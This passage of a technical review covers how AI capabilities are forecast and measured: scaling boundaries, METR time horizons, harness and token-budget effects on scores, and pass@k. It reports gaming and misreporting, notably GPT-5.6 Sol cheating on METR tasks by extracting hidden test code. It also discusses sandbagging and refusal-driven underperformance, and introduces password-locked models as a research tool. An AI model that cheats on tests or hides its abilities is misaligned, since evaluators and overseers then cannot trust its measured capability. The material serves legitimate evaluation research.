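Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%, but a 2-point shortfall doubles the share of models that beat the boundary, from 2% to 4%. The later periods were only three months long, and the test covered only compute levels present in both periods. It therefore shows that the boundaries were fairly stable from one quarter to the next, but not that they extend to larger models.

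A longer test is more reassuring. The team evaluated 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026, and the best results generally still fell below the old boundaries. The main exception was mathematics.

The boundary for mathematics probably moved because mathematics depends so much on post-training. Pretrained models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, but far below it on MATH and IFEval, where better post-training could therefore raise scores much more. In a separate fit based on parameter count, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%.

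The researchers also report that, at fixed compute, the MATH boundary rose mainly for high-compute models. That seems to conflict with the huge gain at 13 billion parameters. A likely explanation is that developers now train small models on far more text, so a recent 13-billion-parameter model may count as high-compute. Memorised test questions could also have raised the scores. The team looked for this on AIME 2025, another maths test, by checking whether models released after the questions became public did better than expected from their scores on an older maths test. They found no clear evidence in 90 models ($p = 0.15$), but couldn't rule out a modest effect.

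Models with the same pretraining compute can therefore differ widely in ability, and the size of the difference depends on the task. At a given level of compute, post-training changes factual knowledge relatively little, but an estimate of mathematical ability from compute alone could be badly out of date within a year. This is a problem for rules that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, because later models below the same threshold can be much more capable. The estimated capability boundary would also be too low if a new training method worked much better than those in the data.

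### An index of many benchmarks

Companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so many forecasters plot ability against release date instead. Date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, data and training methods.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 59 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models. It estimates a single ability score for each model with an item response formula of the kind introduced earlier. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that the score expected from guessing becomes zero. It also lowers the maximum score for benchmarks with known faults, such as the first version of FrontierMath,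 where about 40% of the problems had errors. It uses each model's best score across settings.

Epoch's figures on the index are about 126 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no meaning outside the index, so a safety team would learn little from a forecast of 181 for September 2027 until someone translated it into expected scores on particular tasks.

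### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has units that people can understand. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs models on the same tasks and fits

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. With $a = 0.6$, for example, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in two hours. It describes success on tasks like those in METR's set.

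The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks are in that set. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 21, while 131 days multiplies it by about 48.

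A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth while the best models were crossing that range, in which case extending the trend would overestimate later growth.

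In more recent estimates, the doubling time is about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The original tasks are now largely too easy to measure the latest models. On METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also skips some releases, so the series has gaps.

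Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

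Forecasters often use METR's horizon to predict when AI could take over long projects. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI already contradict such predictions. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a different long-term rate. But Naam's explanation is plausible: benchmark designers choose tasks that software can grade, and much real work is harder to specify and check. It is therefore safer to read a forecast of METR's horizon as a forecast about gradable tasks than about jobs.

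### A steady index and a jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player must discover the rules and goal by acting, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. At its usual rate, the best score on the Epoch index would have risen by only about 7 points in those six months.

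One reason the index didn't register the jump is simply that ARC-AGI-3 is not on Epoch's list of 59 benchmarks, although the two earlier versions are. But steady progress and a jump would be compatible even if it were, because in the item response formula a steady rise in ability $\theta$ can produce a sudden rise in scores. What rises steadily is the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $a(\theta - b)$. Here are the best scores on the Standard harness in that form, treating the score as if it were a success rate:

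| 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by roughly 1 a month in both intervals. At that rate, a score goes from 10% to 90% in a little over four months. The jump could therefore reflect ordinary progress on a test where scores rise very steeply with ability. ARC Prize instead calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Three results from two companies are too few to show which interpretation is right, particularly since the log-odds of a score near zero are very uncertain.

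Even if the steady reading is right, it would have been little help in March, when all the scores were still near zero. An index that averages dozens of tests can be easy to forecast even when it is hard to predict when scores on a particular test will jump. Different tests have their jumps at different times, and the average hides this.

The size of the jump also depends on the test conditions. Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, and rose to 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that such features tripled an earlier model's scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also on a company-specific harness.

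ARC Prize, which designed the test, had forecast that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people even when they solved a game. But with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* how well agents would do in January 2026. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The team fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then used a sigmoid to relate rating to benchmark score.

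They first tested six methods on 38 older models by hiding the later releases. Using the Elo rating as an intermediate step gave a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to release date. Using the first principal component of the benchmark scores instead did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more frontier models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast almost a year ahead would be.

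Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using a simple harness that gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor. They expected 87% with the best publicly known harnesses. The gap reflected the results at the time, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple harness and 62% with the best one.

The best results developers had published by January 2026 were just above 80%, such as the 80.9% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The high forecast overshot by about 6 points. That is a good result for such a simple method, since a forecast of no progress would have been almost 20 points too low. Part of the error may come from the sigmoid's ceiling of 100%, which no system can honestly reach if some of the benchmark's tests are faulty.

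The low forecast did much worse. With mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems. The harnesses are not identical, but that alone can't explain a difference of 20 points. The probable cause is that newer models are trained to reason at length before answering. Nearly all of Pimpale and colleagues' data came from models that predated such training, and they had warned that it could make progress faster than they forecast. Newer models seem to need much less help from the harness, so the gap between the two forecasts mostly closed.

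The forecasts often had very wide ranges. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A range that wide is justified with only eight models to fit, but it barely helps a safety team plan.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that METR's horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The forecast can't be fully graded yet, but the evidence so far from inside one company points the other way. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved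 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a benchmark index that Anthropic uses (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's steady trend, because Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included unreleased models.

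Those unreleased models changed the estimate, which was 1.7 before Anthropic included the newest of them. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anyone who extrapolates from released models starts from a point developers have already passed, and usually can't tell by how much.

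## Measuring the finished system: tools, compute and attempts

Once a model exists, evaluators can test it directly. But its score still depends heavily on the tools, compute and number of attempts they allow, so they have to choose these conditions deliberately.

### A measurement from start to finish

Evaluators should fix the tasks and the scoring rule before they see any results. This includes choices that look minor, such as which answer counts if the model submits several. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) normally counted a run as a success if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most of their benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

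The model needs the tools a real user would have. For a programming task, that means at least a command line and a way to run code. For a claim about attackers, it means the tools attackers use. In a simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, the agent had Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking software.

Next, the evaluators improve the prompts and the harness, using practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks. Suppose they instead try 20 prompts on the same 50 test tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The highest score will typically be about 63% by luck alone. If they choose the prompt on the practice tasks, that luck doesn't inflate the reported score.

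They then raise the token budget until the score stops improving, and read the failed runs to find out why. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 34.5% of the runs without feedback ended because the model ran out of tokens. On HealthBench, all the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. More tokens might help the TerminalBench runs that ran out, but probably wouldn't help the HealthBench runs.

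Other failures come from the test itself. An overloaded server caused one of Yu and colleagues' models to score zero. A tool may also crash, the grader may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or the model may refuse a task that a version with fewer safeguards would attempt. After fixing such a fault, the evaluators should repeat every run it could have affected, because repeating only the failures gives the model extra attempts. They also need to read the successful runs, because a model may have found the answer key instead of solving the task.

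Finally, they report the conditions along with the score, as in this invented example: "The model solved 61% of 71 hacking tasks, averaged over five runs per task. It had a command line and Python but no internet access, could submit once, and could use 50 million tokens per run, including text it read more than once. The score was still rising at that limit."

### What larger token budgets reveal

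AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI then extended the work to other fields and summarised the results in *More compute, more capability*. McFadyen and colleagues give most of the technical details.

The main experiment used six models: three successive releases of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the conversation became too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the earlier parts with a summary (compaction). Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right (or its score, on HealthBench), and in the other half it only acknowledged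 the submission. Every task had five runs under each condition.

The team also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The token limits were 50 million for the first test and 100 million for the second.

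One set of long runs was enough to measure performance at every smaller budget. If $s_i$ is the final score of run $i$ and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, the average score at budget $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

The last factor is 1 if the model reached that point within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the model would work the same way with a smaller limit. A model that is told it has few tokens left might take shortcuts.

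On the capture-the-flag tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks, roughly six of the 71, required at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI also looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Even in these runs, tasks that take skilled humans longer needed more tokens. The fitted relation is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, so evaluators shouldn't use either to set a precise token limit. But in both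 cases longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that would show the strongest abilities.

When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best recent models, and from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for another recent model. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI had earlier noted takes 12 hours. Still, a horizon several times longer than the low-budget estimate seems well supported.

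The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, for instance, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed, counting a task only if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on five of the six benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. So most of the progress was in what models could do with a large budget, and tests with a small budget miss much of it.

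### Where more tokens stop helping

Outside cybersecurity, the gains varied a lot. McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at the limits that published tests typically use with the scores at their own much larger limits:

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
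| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are smaller than the improvement of about 25% on software engineering in AISI's summary, but the two comparisons start from different token budgets. AISI went from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while the table starts from 7 to 16 million, the upper end of the limits in common use. More tokens help a lot with software tasks, but published tests with the highest token limits already capture most of the gain.

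On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit, and a model can't check medical advice that way. This is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues also mention that the models may lack the knowledge, the harness may not suit the task, or the grading model may fail to detect further improvement.

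More compute doesn't always help in cybersecurity either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. But extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker runs. An evaluator who tested both on the same small budget would therefore understate attack skills more than defence skills.

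To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

The gain $g$ is the number of points a model's score rises per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if $g$ is below 1. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million has $g \approx 5$, so its curve is still rising. By this test, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

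A curve can flatten because the harness limits the number of steps or because the model has lost track of its earlier work, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached a ceiling. Two flat curves can also have opposite causes. In The Last Ones, the oldest model tested levelled off, probably because it wasn't capable enough to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

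Large budgets are expensive, and some researchers prefer small ones. *CT0* (2026), about a model for cybersecurity, reports Cybench results with one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. It argues that scores are comparable only under a fixed, disclosed budget, and that a best-of-several score with long reasoning shouldn't be plotted on the same graph. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the low scores aren't evidence that a model can't do the tasks. Comparisons at a single small budget can also mislead if one model makes much better use of extra tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range.

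Evaluators also have to say which tokens they count. An agent usually re-reads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens, even if the agent wrote only a small fraction of them. Providers store, or cache, this repeated text and charge less for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives agents 100 million tokens per task, counts cached text. It argues that the amount an agent can re-read per step has an upper limit, so leaving cached text out would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. The shift still matters when comparing two published budgets, because 10 million tokens under one rule may be 1 million under the other.

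### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can spend a budget on one long run, in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes, or on several shorter, independent runs. The usual measure for the second approach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model has made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

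The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 67% for a success rate of 20%. This formula gives results that are too low on average when $p$ is estimated from a few attempts.

Over a whole benchmark, pass@k separates unreliable models from incapable ones. One model might succeed half the time on every task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both would have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first model's score would rise to 99.9% while the second's would stay at 50%.

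McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. Ten short runs raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where they counted any answer scoring above the median as a success. The gains were smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (67.3% to 70.1%) and FrontierMath (62.5% to 65.3%).

On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs sharing a token budget beat one run using all of it once the budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this happened only somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens. The likely reason is that an exam answer is short, so a tenth of the budget is enough for a full attempt. A difficult programming task needs a long run, and ten short ones may all stop too early. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with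 ten short runs than with one long one. Evaluators who rely only on repeated short attempts may therefore increasingly underestimate new models.

### When the best of many attempts flatters a model

Pass@k is a fair measure when the user has the resources for $k$ attempts, can easily recognise a success and suffers little from the failures. For example, a mathematician with software that checks proofs can use any correct proof among the $k$ attempts.

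The 28-point gain on HealthBench shows that the models' answers vary in quality and that a perfect grader could pick a good one. It doesn't show that patients would get better advice, because a patient who receives ten answers usually can't tell which is best. Telling a model whether its answer is right can be similarly unrealistic, since someone who could do that for an exam question would often already know the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25.2 points when the harness told it whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't.

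In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extend the best-of-many idea to a group of models. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. If a perfect selector sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, the error rate would be on average 54% lower than the best single model's. If every model made ten attempts and a perfect judge picked the best answer, the error rate would be 82% lower.

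Based on this result, the paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", which is misleading. The 82% refers to the share of errors that disappeared, while average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. The result also took up to 210 attempts per question and cost, on average, about 55 times as much as using the best single model. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a judge who makes no mistakes and costs nothing. They also think cheaper methods could achieve much of the gain.

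Their results on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have four answer options, show how the measure can overstate ability. The best single model scored 94%. When each of the 21 models made one attempt and a perfect judge picked the right answer if there was one, the score was 100%. But 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time. The models clearly know most of the material, but the 6-point gain could be luck. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

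The gain on TerminalBench is more meaningful because its tests are hard to pass by guessing. The score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, while the cost per task rose from about $2.60 to $123. This is useful evidence about what a well-funded group could do with all 21 models and a reliable way to check the results, but weak evidence about any single model.

Choosing the best model for each question can also overstate accuracy. If 21 models all have a 50% chance of getting a question right and each makes ten attempts, the luckiest will get about eight right. Taking that 80% at face value would overestimate how well the model would do next time, just as with the 20 prompts earlier. Fowler and colleagues show that this bias grows with the number of models and shrinks as each makes more attempts. Their 54% figure corrects for it. Without the correction, they would have overestimated accuracy by 1.2% on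 average, and by much more on some benchmarks.

### How the harness changes the score

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came out on the same day. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

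The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter, so memory accounts for most of the difference. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run on the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, evidently because better memory kept the model from working out the same things repeatedly.

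OpenAI had described this problem in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As mentioned earlier, keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's diagnosis.

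OpenAI and ARC Prize still disagree about which score should count. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings it uses in its own products, since its models are trained to work with them. ARC Prize wants to compare all companies' models through the same simple interface, and thinks a truly general system should be able to handle it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score matters more for a claim about what Astra can do, because a real user can get that performance.

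Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but a good part of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

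A specialised harness doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither of these coding products, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, beat METR's own harnesses in tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised METR's harness as "almost certainly worse" than both products, but the critic later conceded in a comment that they had missed these tests and found the result surprising. The difference from ARC-AGI-3 may be that losing the model's memory greatly reduces performance, whereas refining an already decent harness adds little. Two models are too few to be sure, so evaluators should try at least one alternative harness for each new model.

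### How to score a run in which the model cheated

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

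METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these robust. The first has a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours, and the second has a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

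Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but the model might have been able to solve the task properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success rewards the model for skills the task wasn't meant to measure, although finding a flaw in a test environment may be evidence of hacking ability. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated could bias the result in either direction, because models probably don't cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks.

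The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. Evaluators can also make the rules clearer, since METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. If neither is possible, they should publish the results under all three rules, as METR did. METR had to base its overall judgment instead on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing systems.

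### Do developers test their own models hard enough?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argues that developers underestimate their models because they don't try hard enough to get the best performance out of them. His clearest example is a subset of RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks:

| Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 |
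| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.24 |
| METR | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 |

The older model did more than twice as well in METR's tests as the newer one did in Anthropic's. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic wrote that its scores "are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he allows that there may be a good reason. The two teams might have used different time limits or counted attempts differently. The comparison is good evidence that the setup mattered more than the model version, but it doesn't show which part of the setup was responsible.

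He also cites cybersecurity tests on which Meta had reported a score of 5% and other researchers reached 100%. The higher score appears to come from the Project Naptime work described earlier, in which case part of the rise came from allowing several attempts. Stein-Perlman points out that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta had relied on the low scores to rule out danger.

The number of attempts also affected the result of Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability at the time. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had previously planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. This is a strong argument for allowing several attempts in a safety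 test, since the company wants a warning before the model becomes reliable.

One reader replied that weak elicitation matters less than it seems, because the benchmarks leave out things that make real work hard, such as remembering a lot over a long period. Many tests may well have this flaw, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and an evaluator who knows about both should try to correct both.

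Stein-Perlman's examples date from 2025, and reporting is still patchy. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, mostly from 2025 and 2026, including developers' announcements, model documentation and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 56% gave no number of runs per task, and 46% gave no number of submissions per run. A reader usually couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the model's ability or the limit on its compute. The sources mostly covered ordinary benchmark results, so they are only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous abilities.

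Some recent reports disclose more about test conditions. Anthropic reported a limit of 1 million tokens per task for Claude Mythos Preview on TerminalBench, though AISI's results suggest that this is too low to show a model's full ability. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an OpenAI result for GPT-6 Astra of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled programs, so readers at least know how many attempts the score allowed. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Such access helps outside testers avoid the kind of gap that appeared on RE-Bench.

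AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets. For each evaluation, it is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Running every test at that budget may be too expensive, so AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

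## Finding abilities that a model hides

A model with good tools and a large token budget can still score well below its capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a capability as hidden from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they don't know that prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words into English, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

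### Why an ability stays hidden

A model's abilities often stay hidden simply because nobody has found the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Someone who tested those models only with such prompts would have underestimated them, although the models had no reason to mislead anyone.

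Safety training can also suppress an ability. This is easy to see when the model openly refuses, but harder to spot when a developer has tried to train dangerous knowledge out of it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which such training only hid the knowledge, and jailbreaks brought it back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model trained not to refuse may stop refusing explicitly but still give poor answers, which keeps its score low.

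Finally, the model may sandbag, meaning that it does worse because it treats the situation as a test. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and safety refusals because the underperformance is strategic and depends on the context. Researchers can induce sandbagging by instructing or training a model to underperform, but it could also arise from objectives that the model picked up in training. The paper cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled scenarios without being told to.

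All three causes produce the same low score, but they call for different responses. If the prompt was bad, a better one is enough. If the model is sandbagging, a new prompt may change nothing, and the evaluators also have to question its results on every other test.

### Password-locked models

If a new method for finding hidden abilities doesn't change a model's score, the method may have failed, or the model may have had nothing to hide. To tell which, researchers need to test the method on models whose true ability they know, and few natural examples exist.

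Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made their own. A password-locked model performs well only if the prompt contains a certain password. The researchers take a capable model and train it on

$$D = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

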